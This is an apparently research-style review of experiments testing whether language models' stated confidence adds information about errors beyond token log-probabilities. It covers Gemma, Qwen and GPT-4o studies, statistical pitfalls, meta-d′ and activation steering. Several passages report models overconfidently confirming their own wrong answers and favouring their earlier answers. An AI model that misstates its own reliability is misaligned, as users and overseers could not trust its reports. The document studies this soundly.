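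The model should state its confidence before it makes any decision about the answer. If it has already written "no, this is wrong", a low confidence rating may only reflect that sentence. In Kumaran's experiments, the prompt that asked for confidence did not mention that the model would later have to stand by the answer or abstain.

Written reasoning creates a different problem, because a model that has just written "so the answer must be B" will give "B" a probability near one, however doubtful the earlier steps were. The self-report can draw on those doubts and will then beat the answer log-probability simply by using what is already in the text. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* notes that its first-token probabilities do not measure the probability of a reasoning model's final answer, and Kumaran treats answer log-probabilities in reasoning models as only a partial reference. Experimenters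 can address this by forbidding written reasoning or by giving the same text to every predictor, including the outside reader.

It also helps to test answers that the model did not write. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma to verify wrong answers from elsewhere and found a sensitivity (d′) of 2.57 for plausible ones and 5.08 for unrelated ones, compared with 1.67 for its own answers. This high sensitivity is weak evidence for a second-order signal, because Gemma presumably gives unrelated answers a very low probability, which would be enough to reject them. Supplied answers are more useful when experimenters run each one through the model, record its log-probability, and match it with one of the model's own answers that has the same log-probability. If the self-report then separates right from wrong equally well in both groups, the model is probably judging the text without using anything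 left over from producing it.

Finally, experimenters need enough cases where the verdict conflicts with the truth. On Gemma's trivia questions the two agree about 82% of the time, so a signal that tracks the verdict will also appear to track the truth. Gemma's hit and false-alarm rates imply that it confirmed about 1,200 wrong answers but rejected only about 110 right ones. An experiment that relied on rejected right answers would need far more questions, or harder ones.

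### Why a nested regression can mislead

The standard test fits a regression with log-probability and then adds the self-report. A gain may seem to prove that there is a second source of information, but two noisy measurements of one source produce the same gain. Let T be a single underlying signal with variance 1, such as how strongly the network associates Babbage's birth with Cambridge. Let the summary and the self-report be

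S = T + e₁ and R = T + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are independent errors, each also with variance 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, take T itself as the outcome. S alone explains 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 of the variance. The average of S and R has an error variance of only ½, so together they explain 1/(1 + ½) = 0.67. The self-report accounts for a third of what S left unexplained, although there is no second source.

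Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show how common this mistake can be in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. In their example, ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days. They simulate 120 days and control for people's ratings of how hot it feels, which have a reliability of 0.40, instead of the recorded temperature. Ice cream sales then appear to predict deaths beyond the effect of heat in 92% of 10,000 simulations. Larger samples make the problem worse because they make the leftover association easier to detect. At the same reliability, the false-positive rate is 19% in one scenario with 300 observations and 76% in another with 30,000, even though the second scenario has weaker correlations. A tiny p-value from 7,000 trivia questions therefore rules out chance, but the signal could still be a noisy copy.

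Adding the self-report to the log-probability improves predictions of correctness, so I(R; Y | S) is above zero and the log-probability claim is true. This gain doesn't show that a separate evaluation produced the self-report. Whether one did may not matter for an agent that only needs a better warning signal, but it matters for Kumaran and colleagues' claim about a second-order architecture.

Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring the first-order signal more reliably. For example, they could rephrase the question several times and compute the log-probability of the same answer after each version. In the example above, k such measurements with independent errors explain k/(k + 1) of the variance, so a second measurement raises the figure from 0.50 to 0.67, but a tenth raises it only from 0.900 to 0.909. As the baseline improves, the self-report's contribution should shrink towards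 zero if it is just another measurement of the same signal, but part of it should remain if the self-report draws on something else. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the underlying signals from several measurements of each and can show how reliable a control would have to be for the result to disappear.

A related difficulty arises in Kumaran's analysis of verbal confidence, which compares two accounts. In the first, verbal confidence is a truth signal plus random noise, and the model abstains whenever the total falls below a threshold. The second adds a component that reflects the model's readiness to commit and is unrelated to truth. Kumaran removes the part of verbal confidence that log-probabilities can predict, and argues that under the first account the remainder should predict neither correctness nor abstention.

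That does not follow if the model applies its threshold to the noisy total, because noise that lowers the total also makes the model abstain. If signal and noise have equal variances and the threshold is at the midpoint, the noise alone would predict abstention with an AUROC of 0.83. Kumaran's prediction holds only if the noise affects the stated number and not the decision. A remainder that predicts abstention but not correctness would therefore show that the stated number and the decision share something unrelated to correctness, but not whether it is a signal of commitment or an error common to both.

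### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Psychologists have a measure that seems designed for this problem, based on the premise that confidence depends on how well the person does the task. *The future of metacognition research* notes that the AUROC of confidence is independent of a general tendency to be confident, but still changes with task performance. A higher AUROC can therefore mean better self-evaluation or just an easier task.

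Suppose that a model has to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative and then rate its confidence. Its sensitivity on the task, d′, measures how well its choices separate positive sentences from negative ones. Signal detection theory then predicts how confidence should behave in an ideal observer, who bases both the choice and the rating on the same evidence and wastes none of it. For each value of d′ there is a predicted pattern of high and low ratings among right and wrong choices. Meta-d′ is the value whose predicted pattern best fits the ratings that the model actually gave, and the M-ratio compares the two:

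M = meta-d′ / d′

If d′ is 1.5 and meta-d′ is 1.2, M is 0.8, and the confidence ratings reflect only some of the evidence behind the choices. An M of 1 means that they reflect all of it. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), an M above 1 indicates that confidence draws on information beyond what drove the choice. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback*, a study of human learning, gives the example of a subject who uses additional information after the initial choice. The post-decisional and second-order accounts therefore allow for an M above 1, which an ideal first-order observer could not produce.

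*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) reports the M-ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it, with 10,000 to 20,000 trials per task. The M-ratio was above 0.5 but clearly below 1 in all nine combinations of model and task. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the models' confidence contains extra information.

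It doesn't rule out such information either, because the ratio combines gains with losses. A model could have useful second-order evidence and still score below 1 if it lost even more in converting that evidence into a five-point rating. An M above 1 would be ambiguous too. Sampling a choice at temperature 1 adds noise to the choice but not to the probabilities behind it. Confidence read from those probabilities could then track accuracy better than the choices would suggest, even without a second source of evidence. The ratio compares confidence with the evidence visible in the choices, whereas all four claims above compare confidence with the output distribution.

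Psychologists also disagree about how well the ratio works for people. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, objects that it still depends on task performance. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, accepts the criticisms but finds no clearly better alternative. For language models, the type of task is the more serious restriction. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that meta-d′ strictly applies only to choices between two alternatives, which excludes open-ended questions such as "Where was Charles Babbage born?"

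### Cacioli's attempt to apply the ratio to open questions

The first version of Cacioli's study ignored this restriction. It tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and two versions of Llama 3. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. Cacioli measured confidence by the length-normalised log-probability of the answer and computed an M-ratio for each model. Mistral had the highest d′ (1.60) but the lowest M-ratio (0.85), while the other three models had M-ratios between 0.98 and 1.05. Cacioli concluded that Mistral had the most knowledge but the worst self-monitoring.

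The current version withdraws the ratio for open questions because they contain no two-way decision from which to calculate d′. The first version calculated d′ from how far apart right and wrong answers were in log-probability, then fitted meta-d′ to the same log-probabilities sorted into eight bins. Both numbers described the same pair of distributions, so a ratio close to 1 was almost inevitable. Mistral's low value may have arisen because its distributions departed furthest from the equal variances that the calculation assumes. Because log-probabilities were also used as the confidence measure, the ratio could not have detected information beyond them.

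Cacioli now divides the mutual information between confidence and correctness by the entropy of correctness, which gives the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. For Gemma 2, this share was 8% on science and technology questions and 28% on popular culture. The overall share varied by a factor of almost two across the four models and ranked them in the same order as the AUROC. In the first version, the M-ratio and the AUROC had ranked the models in opposite orders.

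A second correction concerns how answers were scored. An intermediate version had reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. Cacioli then found that the automatic scorer had wrongly rejected many answers from the most verbose model, and with better labels the pattern disappeared on one of the two question sets. Human checks suggest that 18.4% of the answers the improved scorer still rejects are right, and this rate differs between models by a factor of 2.4. Such scoring errors could easily create a false second-order signal. If a scorer penalises long answers and a model states lower confidence in them, the self-report will predict which correct answers are marked wrong.

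Some of the results held after the corrections. When Llama-3-Base answered only the half of the questions on which its log-probability was highest, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%. Gemma 2, whose log-probabilities were the least informative, improved from 62.7% to 80.1%. Any self-report has to add to the gains that log-probabilities already provide. We can measure what it adds by conditioning the same kind of measure on S. The ratio I(R; Y | S) / H(Y | S) is the share of the uncertainty about Y that remains once S is known and that the self-report removes.

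### A complete design

A laboratory with an open-weight model could test all four claims on a single set of questions. One workable procedure would be:

1. Collect 12,000 short-answer questions from several fields. Use 8,000 to train the predictors and keep 4,000 for the final test, with related questions on the same side of the split.
2. Have the model answer each question with greedy decoding and no written reasoning. Record the answer log-probability, the entropy, the margin and the twenty most probable tokens at every position.
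3. Compute the log-probability of the same answer after ten rewordings of the question. Separately, sample 100 answers to the original question at temperature 1 and group them by meaning.
4. In a new prompt, show the question and the answer and ask for a confidence between 0 and 100. Record the digit probabilities as well as the number. Ask for the verdict only afterwards, in another new prompt that does not show the confidence.
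5. Score the answers automatically, then have people who cannot see the model's confidence check a random sample of accepted and rejected answers, with extra checks on long ones.
6. Ask five other models the same questions to estimate difficulty. Train two further models, one of similar ability and one stronger, to predict correctness from the question and the answer.

For each of the four baselines, the researchers would fit two flexible predictors of correctness, one with the self-report and one without, and compare their average log loss on the 4,000 test questions. Every baseline would include difficulty, P(IK) and the surface features of the text. If the difference in loss between the two predictors has a standard deviation of 0.3 bits per question, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.005 bits, so the experiment could detect a gain of 0.02 bits. The researchers should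 choose the smallest gain they would count as meaningful before they look at the test set.

The researchers could interpret the gain from adding the self-report by comparing it with the gain from two substitutes. The first is the same self-reports, shuffled among answers to which the baseline gives similar probabilities. Any gain that remained would point to a fault in the procedure. The second is one of the ten reworded log-probabilities, left out of the baseline and added in place of the self-report. This would show how much a noisy copy of the baseline's signal contributes. If the self-report adds clearly more than this copy, and still does when the baseline includes more rewordings, it is hard to explain as another reading of the same signal.

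The researchers would then repeat the comparison separately for answers that the model confirmed and answers that it rejected. A self-report that predicts correctness only when they pool the two groups may add no information to the verdict. They could also check whether it matters who wrote the text by using supplied answers matched on log-probability.

The point at which the gain disappears would indicate its likely source. If it disappears once the baseline includes entropy and the leading alternatives, the model's report summarised its token probabilities better than their mean does. If it disappears once the sampled answers are added, the report was an estimate of the model's own consistency, which an agent could use instead of drawing 100 samples. If it disappears only once the outside readers' predictions are added, the model was detecting errors that another model could also detect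 from the text, and a developer could use either one to catch them.

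## Whether verbal confidence tracks errors or the model's own verdict

If a model states low confidence in "Cambridge", that may mean the answer is wrong, or only that the model will reject it when asked about it again. In two studies from Google DeepMind, verbal confidence predicted what the model would do with its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The first, by Kumaran and colleagues in April 2026, compared verbal confidence with the model's later verdict on its answer. The second, by Kumaran alone in June, compared it with the model's later decision to stand by the answer or abstain.

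### How Gemma judged its own trivia answers

Kumaran and colleagues put 7,227 TriviaQA questions to Gemma 3 27B in three stages. First, the model gave a short answer and one of ten confidence classes, without reasoning. A new prompt then showed it the question and its answer, labeled "Your answer", and asked it to say, with Y or N, whether the answer was correct. A third prompt repeated this exchange, including the Y or N, and asked what the model believed the correct answer was. GPT-4o scored both answers. Its scores agreed with exact string matching on 93.2% of first answers and 83.8% of second answers, which were wordier. The results for second answers are therefore less certain.

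Per 1,000 questions, Gemma gets 755 right and 245 wrong. It confirms 98% of the right answers (its hit rate) and 68% of the wrong ones (its false-alarm rate), so it flags about 15 right answers and 78 wrong ones. (The exact count in the appendix, 540 rejected errors out of 1,764, gives 75 wrong ones instead of 78.) About 84% of the flagged answers are therefore wrong. The other 167 errors are among the 907 answers Gemma confirms, so a user who kept only the confirmed answers would cut the error rate from 24.5% to 18%.

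At the third stage, Gemma changed 856 of its 1,764 wrong answers, including 328 that it had just confirmed. About a third of the changes produced a right answer, whichever verdict came before. Gemma's strong tendency to answer "Y" therefore masks some uncertainty that still affects its next answer.

### What predicted the verdict

Kumaran and colleagues next tested which earlier measurements predict the model's Y or N verdict. A logistic regression using only the answer log-probability reached an AUROC of 0.668, and adding verbal confidence raised it to 0.832. With both predictors on a common scale, the coefficient was 0.51 for verbal confidence and 0.10 for log-probability. Among wrong answers alone, verbal confidence predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.737, while log-probability did no better than chance, at 0.481. The appendix gives 0.703 and 0.530 for what appears to be the same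 comparison, but the difference between the predictors is large in both cases.

They conclude that this rules out a first-order account. It does rule out the simplest one, in which Gemma's stated confidence depends only on the mean log-probability, because stated confidence could not then predict the verdict so much better than the mean log-probability does. But a second noisy reading of the same underlying signal could still produce part of the gain, as could token probabilities that the mean leaves out.

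The more serious weakness, noted in the previous section, is that the regressions predict the model's verdict on its own answer, not whether the answer is correct. This is clearest in the comparison among wrong answers, where correctness does not vary. The 0.737 measures how well verbal confidence predicts which wrong answers Gemma will judge wrong, not how well it separates wrong answers from right ones.

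Log-probability predicted correctness slightly better than verbal confidence did (AUROC 0.76 against 0.74). Kumaran and colleagues consider the model's later verdict the more informative test, because any useful confidence signal should predict correctness but need not predict that verdict. This is a fair reason to study the verdict, but they report no regression that predicts correctness from both measures together. Their trivia results therefore don't show whether verbal confidence contains information about errors that log-probability lacks.

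### Whether the verdict adds information about correctness

A developer who wants to catch errors would also want to know whether the verdict predicts correctness beyond what log-probability already predicts. Kumaran and colleagues do not report a test of this in the main text or the appendix, but two of their other results imply an answer.

The first is a regression in the opposite direction. When they predicted the verdict from log-probability and also from whether the answer was right, the AUROC was 0.766, compared with 0.668 for log-probability alone. Conditional information is symmetric. With V for the verdict, Y for correctness and S for the log-probability,

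I(V; Y | S) = I(Y; V | S)

If knowing whether an answer is correct helps predict the model's verdict among answers with the same log-probability, then knowing the verdict also helps predict which of those answers are correct. The size of the effect is uncertain because, in the appendix, correctness alone has an AUROC of 0.843, oddly higher than that of correctness and log-probability together.

The second result is that log-probability did no better than chance at predicting which wrong answers Gemma rejected. Gemma rejected about 31% of its errors, whether their log-probability was high or low. If the verdict depended on log-probability and nothing else related to the truth, Gemma would also reject about 31% of right answers with the same log-probabilities. It rejected only 2% of right answers. The AUROC of 0.76 implies that the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers overlap a great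 deal, so a lack of comparable answers cannot explain the difference.

We can roughly estimate how much better the verdict is by assuming that the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.76 would then correspond to a d′ of 1.00, compared with 1.67 for the verdict. Gemma rejects 93 of every 1,000 answers, of which 78 are errors and 15 are right. If a developer instead flagged the 93 answers with the lowest log-probability, we estimate that 59 would be errors and 34 would be right. Real log-probabilities may not follow normal curves, and anyone with the data could replace this estimate with a count.

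The log-probability claim, the weakest of the four from the previous section, therefore probably holds for Gemma's verdict. The evidence that it holds for Gemma's verbal confidence is weaker. Neither result tests the stronger claims, because the only first-order baseline was one average per answer.

### A smaller model and a different task

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba, on 3,500 trivia questions. Qwen's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%. It confirmed 95% of its right answers and 50.4% of its wrong ones. Its sensitivity was almost the same as Gemma's (d′ = 1.63), with a weaker bias towards "yes" (c = −0.83). Per 1,000 questions, it would flag about 206 of 415 errors and 29 of 585 right answers. Qwen was less accurate than Gemma but flagged a larger share of its errors. When it changed a wrong answer, the new answer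 was right only 27% of the time.

The ranking of the two predictors did not replicate in Qwen, where log-probability alone predicted the verdict better than verbal confidence alone (0.750 against 0.703) and the two together reached 0.812. Among wrong answers, verbal confidence was still the better predictor (0.655 against 0.534). In both models, verbal confidence adds information about the verdict beyond log-probability, but only Gemma showed the large advantage over log-probability.

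The other replication tested Gemma on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs that the model must label as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Gemma almost never changed its answer on the entailment and contradiction items, so Kumaran and colleagues analysed only the 3,395 neutral ones. On these, Gemma confirmed 54.7% of its right answers and 33.9% of its wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.53, and no longer leaned towards "yes". Adding verbal confidence still improved the prediction of the verdict, but only slightly, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 13.5, compared with 839.4 on trivia. Among wrong answers, verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.567.

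Gemma's stated confidence was also misleading on this task. Among the answers Gemma later confirmed, it averaged 0.614 for wrong ones and 0.566 for right ones. An agent that relied on this number would, on average, have trusted the undetected errors more than the correct answers. In the model's behaviour, the effect that Kumaran and colleagues describe as general across tasks is strong on one task and barely present on the other. They found a much stronger signal in the model's activations on both tasks.

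### Committing to an answer or abstaining

Kumaran based the second study on experiments with rats. A rat smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. It then either waits for a delayed reward, which comes only if the choice was correct, or gives up and starts a new trial. Its willingness to wait shows how confident it is. A language model can state its confidence separately, so the experimenter can compare that confidence with both the model's later decision and whether its answer was correct.

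Each model first chose an answer. It then received that answer in a separate prompt and rated its confidence, either as one of ten classes or as a number from 0 to 100. This prompt didn't mention any later decision. In a third prompt, the model received the answer again and chose whether to output it to the user or abstain. The standard version of this third prompt included an instruction to be cautious and a warning that some questions had no correct option listed. A neutral version left out the warning.

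Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. The questions were factual ones from SimpleQA, which Kumaran had converted to a four-option format, and ten-option science questions from MMLU-Pro. Multiple choice gives log-probability an advantage because the model answers with a single digit. Probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer, and the experimenter can read the probability of every option.

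Kumaran also calibrated these probabilities on separate questions, by dividing the log-probabilities ℓ by a temperature T* before converting them back:

calibrated confidence = softmax(ℓ / T*) for the chosen option

The fitted temperatures ranged from 3.4 to 7.8, which means the raw probabilities were far too extreme. Gemma 3's temperature on SimpleQA, for example, was 5.1. If two options differ by 5 in log-probability, calibration at that temperature lowers the probability of the better option from 0.993 to 0.73.

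The models abstained at very different rates, from 6% of questions to 83%. In all eight combinations of model and test, they abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, though sometimes only slightly. GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong SimpleQA answers and 65% of its right ones, while Gemma 4 withheld 17% and 14%. If we count answering as a "yes" verdict, these rates give d′ values of 0.63 and 0.12. Gemma 3's rates on the same questions give 0.37, compared with 1.67 for its verdicts on trivia. The difference may arise because these questions are harder and have plausible wrong options, or because the decision to abstain involves caution as well as belief. Abstention detected errors poorly in this experiment, so a signal that predicts abstention well need not predict errors well.

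### The decision-truth gap

To compare the two outcomes, Kumaran defined the decision-truth gap of a confidence signal as

Δ = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness)

with both terms computed on the same questions. A positive gap means that the signal predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right. The table gives the two AUROCs for the SimpleQA questions, with confidence stated as a class.

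| Model | Verbal confidence, correctness | Verbal confidence, abstention | Log-probability, correctness | Log-probability, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Gemma 4's verbal confidence predicted its decisions well but its errors hardly at all. Across both tests and all four models, verbal confidence predicted decisions better than errors, by a gap of 0.05 to 0.26 with a median of 0.13. The median gap for log-probability was only 0.02, though it was 0.14 for Gemma 3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA. When Kumaran switched to the neutral prompt, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gaps for verbal confidence remained, with a median of 0.16, so the wording of the warning does not explain them.

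Verbal confidence can predict abstention better than correctness even when it is the best available estimate of correctness. Suppose a model abstained exactly when its stated confidence fell below 50%. Its confidence would then predict abstention with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for correctness would be lower, because some unlikely answers turn out right and some likely ones wrong. A large gap between the two AUROCs may therefore mean only that the decision to abstain closely follows the stated confidence.

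Kumaran recognises that a gap would appear under both of his accounts, the first in which verbal confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness and the second which adds a readiness to commit. He therefore needed another test to distinguish between them.

### Verbal confidence with log-probability removed

The test uses calibrated log-probability as a stand-in for the evidence about correctness. For each model, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts verbal confidence from log-probability, then calculated the residual, which is the stated confidence minus the line's prediction. The residual predicted abstention in all eight cases (median AUROC 0.64) but did not predict correctness (median AUROC 0.49).

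He concludes that verbal confidence is partly tied to commitment, as the second account holds. But noise that affected both the stated confidence and the decision would give the same result, as the previous section explained.

In several cases the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5 (0.41 for Gemma 4 on SimpleQA), so higher residual confidence went with more errors. Kumaran also takes this reversal as evidence against the strongest form of the first account, since with leftover information about the truth, higher residual confidence should go with fewer errors.

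The reversal may be an effect of the coarse confidence scale. Suppose a model rates two answers "Almost certain", or 0.95, but their calibrated log-probability confidences are 0.9 and 0.5. If the fitted line has a slope of 0.2, it predicts a stated confidence 0.08 higher for the first answer. Since the model gave both the same rating, the second answer has the higher residual, and it is also more likely to be wrong. When many answers share a rating, those with lower log-probabilities have higher residuals.

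Kumaran's result for Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro illustrates this. The model's numerical confidence was almost always 100, so it contained almost no information. The residual nevertheless had AUROCs of 0.215 for correctness and 0.177 for abstention, very close to one minus the log-probability's AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.82, respectively. Kumaran sets this case aside as degenerate, but a weaker version of the same effect should occur with ten classes if a model uses only a few of them, and it would lower both AUROCs. The residual's link with abstention is then, if anything, stronger than 0.64 suggests, and the residual could contain a little real information about correctness despite its AUROC of 0.49.

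Kumaran also reports a regression that includes all the signals, which avoids this problem. He measured fit with McFadden's R², the proportion by which the predictors reduce log loss compared with guessing at the base rate, and divided it into a unique part for each signal and a shared part. A signal's unique part is close to the conditional usable information of the previous section. For correctness, the unique part of log-probability made up 42% to 87% of the total, and the unique part of each verbal measure had a median share of 2%. For abstention, the unique part of the stronger verbal measure made up 16% to 64% of the total.

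The largest exceptions for correctness were Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, where the verbal classes alone supplied 13% and 11%. That is about 0.010 and 0.017 bits per question, compared with 0.87 and 0.99 bits of uncertainty about whether the answer was correct. For these models and questions, even the log-probability claim is close to false for verbal confidence, because anyone who can read the option probabilities would learn almost nothing more about errors by asking the model how sure it is.

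The multiple-choice results don't show how the regression would have come out on open trivia questions. Gemma 3's verbal confidence predicted correctness better on those questions (AUROC 0.74) than on SimpleQA with four options (0.56), and log-probability is a less clean measure for free-text answers.

### Models that reason before answering

Kumaran also tested four models that write out their reasoning: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B, and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. He kept the first two tests and added SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions that the models answered in their own words. The decision-truth gap of verbal confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of 0.16.

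But verbal confidence did relatively better at predicting correctness than it had in the other models. It had the higher AUROC in four of the seven combinations of model and benchmark for which log-probabilities were available. The largest difference was for Qwen on MMLU-Pro, where verbal confidence scored 0.70 and log-probability 0.54. For Gemini, the result depended on difficulty. Log-probability did better on SimpleQA (0.69 against 0.64) and MMLU-Pro (0.74 against 0.68), and verbal confidence did better on SuperGPQA (0.63 against 0.58) and Humanity's Last Exam (0.62 against 0.55).

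Part of the reason is that log-probability is hard to measure in such models. On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran cut off the written reasoning at 95% of its length and forced the model to name an option. On SuperGPQA the models had often not settled on an answer by then, so he measured after the reasoning ended, when much of the uncertainty had disappeared from the probabilities. Verbal confidence was therefore better than a weakened form of log-probability. This may not matter to a developer, since the weakened form is the one available.

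Sampling several answers would have provided a stronger baseline for judging verbal confidence. On the 270 questions that Podolak and Verma gave to DeepSeek-R1-32B, semantic entropy from ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.88, while verbal confidence after a similar total of about 220 tokens reached 0.72. The gap was much smaller on factual questions, at 0.89 against 0.84. Kumaran did not include agreement among samples as a predictor, so his results for reasoning models do not show whether verbal confidence contains information that the distribution over whole answers lacks.

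The written reasoning could also explain the decision-truth gap, without any hidden readiness to commit. The model was shown its full reasoning both when it was asked for its confidence and when it later chose whether to commit or abstain. If it had written that it was guessing, that sentence could lower its stated confidence and make it abstain, whether or not the guess was right. An experimenter could test this by having a different model read the reasoning and predict the decision.

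### Bias towards the model's own answer

If stated confidence and later decisions do share an influence unrelated to the truth, it may plausibly be a preference for the model's own earlier answer. Gemma confirmed 68% of its own errors, which fits this idea. To test whether Gemma is also lenient toward other answers, Kumaran and colleagues had it judge foils, wrong answers it had not produced. GPT-4o wrote three foils for each of 1,929 trivia questions: a plausible "hard" one, an "easy" one that was on a related topic but clearly wrong, and one from an unrelated field. The prompt introduced each foil as "The candidate's answer" instead of "Your answer".

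| Answer shown | Wrong answers confirmed | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 |
| Hard foil | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 |
| Easy foil | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 |
| Unrelated foil | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 |

Kumaran and colleagues describe the lean towards "yes" in this table as specific to self-generated answers in one place, but attribute it to the difficulty of the judgement in another. The criterion (c) cannot distinguish between these explanations. Gemma confirmed at least 97% of right answers in every condition, so c moved towards zero mainly because Gemma confirmed fewer wrong answers.

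The errors and foils in this comparison also come from different sets of questions. Gemma's own errors come only from questions it got wrong, while the foils cover all 1,929 questions, most of which it could answer. When Gemma replaced a foil, the new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time, compared with about a third of the time when it replaced its own error. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to Gemma having known most of the answers from the start.

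The figures could arise without Gemma preferring its own answers. Suppose it knew the answers to 75% of the questions, and on the other 25% confirmed hard foils as often as its own errors, 59% of the time. Its overall rate of confirming hard foils would then be 31% if it confirmed 22% of them on the questions it knew. A fair test would use foils only for questions the model had got wrong, or show the same wrong answer twice, once labelled as its own and once as a candidate's.

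Experiments on changes of mind provide better evidence for the bias. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind...* (2025) reports that language models tend to keep their first answer when they receive contrary advice, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. The bias also raised the models' later confidence. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the models were merely copying the answer they could see in the prompt. They compare the effect with experiments in which people first judged a direction of motion as one of two categories, then gave detailed estimates that leaned towards the category they had chosen.

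The title also names an opposite tendency, to lose too much confidence under criticism. *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*, a 2026 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that Kumaran cites, names the same two tendencies. If both operate, the wording of a request to check an answer should matter a good deal. After a neutral request, the model might still favor its first answer, while a request that hints at a mistake might make it abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. The trivia experiment used one neutral wording for all its verdicts, so the 68% may reflect that wording as much as Gemma's knowledge.

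The bias could produce a decision-truth gap. In the abstention study, the prompts for confidence and for the decision both introduced the answer as "Your previous answer". If the model favors its earlier answers more strongly on some questions than on others, for reasons unrelated to whether they are correct, the bias would raise both its stated confidence and its tendency to commit on those questions. The log-probabilities would not reflect this bias, because the model computed them before it had given an answer.

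The foil experiment partly tests whether a bias towards its own answers explains the link between Gemma's stated confidence and its later verdict, because the prompts did not present the foils as Gemma's own. Almost every foil was wrong, so a link there cannot come from telling right answers from wrong ones. Verbal confidence still predicted the verdict, with an AUROC of 0.886 for hard foils and 0.775 for unrelated ones, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 for Gemma's own errors. Some of that strength probably comes from mixing questions Gemma could answer with ones it could not. But the link does not depend on Gemma having written the answer, so a bias towards its own answers can explain at most part of it.

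## The internal signal that follows an answer

Gemma's stated confidence predicted its later verdict even for wrong answers that it hadn't written. The confidence and the verdict may therefore both depend on something the model computes from the question and the answer before anyone asks it to judge them. In March 2026, Kumaran and colleagues looked for that computation in the activations of Gemma 3 27B and traced stated confidence to the post-answer position, the line break directly after the answer. In April, they found that the activation there also predicts the verdict almost perfectly. According to two later papers, this activation may reflect the model's readiness to accept an answer more than whether the answer is right.

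### How to find out what an activation does

These studies rely on six methods, which answer different questions.

| Method | What the experimenter does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Trains a simple classifier or regression on the activations at one position and layer | Does the activation contain the information? |
| Steering | Adds a chosen direction to the activation | Does a shift in this direction change the output? |
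| Patching | Corrupts part of the input, then restores the original activation at one position | Is this activation enough to bring the behaviour back? |
| Ablation | Replaces the activation with an average over many questions | Does the model need this activation? |
| Activation swap | Inserts the activation from another question | Does the activation carry confidence, or only the content of one answer? |
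| Attention blocking | Sets chosen attention weights to zero | By which route does the information travel? |

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. The other five methods avoid this weakness because they change something inside the network and measure the effect on the output. In a swap, for example, an experimenter might take the line-break activation from a question on which Gemma was almost certain and insert it after "Cambridge". If Gemma then states higher confidence in "Cambridge", the inserted activation carried something related to confidence.

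For steering, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and for 25 that it had rated "No chance". They then added a multiple of the difference to the activation h:

v = mean(high confidence) − mean(low confidence)

h′ = h + α · v

They scaled v to 3% of the size of h and set α to 2 or 5. All 50 answers were correct, so v separates answers by stated confidence rather than by correctness.

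Researchers usually express the result of patching as recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Recovery is 0% if restoring the activation makes no difference and 100% if it brings back the original behaviour.

### The route from the answer to the stated confidence

A model could work out its confidence only when asked for it, or it could evaluate each answer automatically and keep the result for later. Kumaran and colleagues call the second cached retrieval. Their prompt contained the question, Gemma's answer and a line break, followed by a description of the ten confidence classes and "Confidence:". The causal mask prevents the model from using later tokens when it processes the line break, so an evaluation found there can't depend on the request for confidence.

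Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon, from which the model produces its confidence, worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages, which lowered the stated confidence on 200 high-confidence answers to the lowest class. Restoring the line-break activation at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's activation recovered none.

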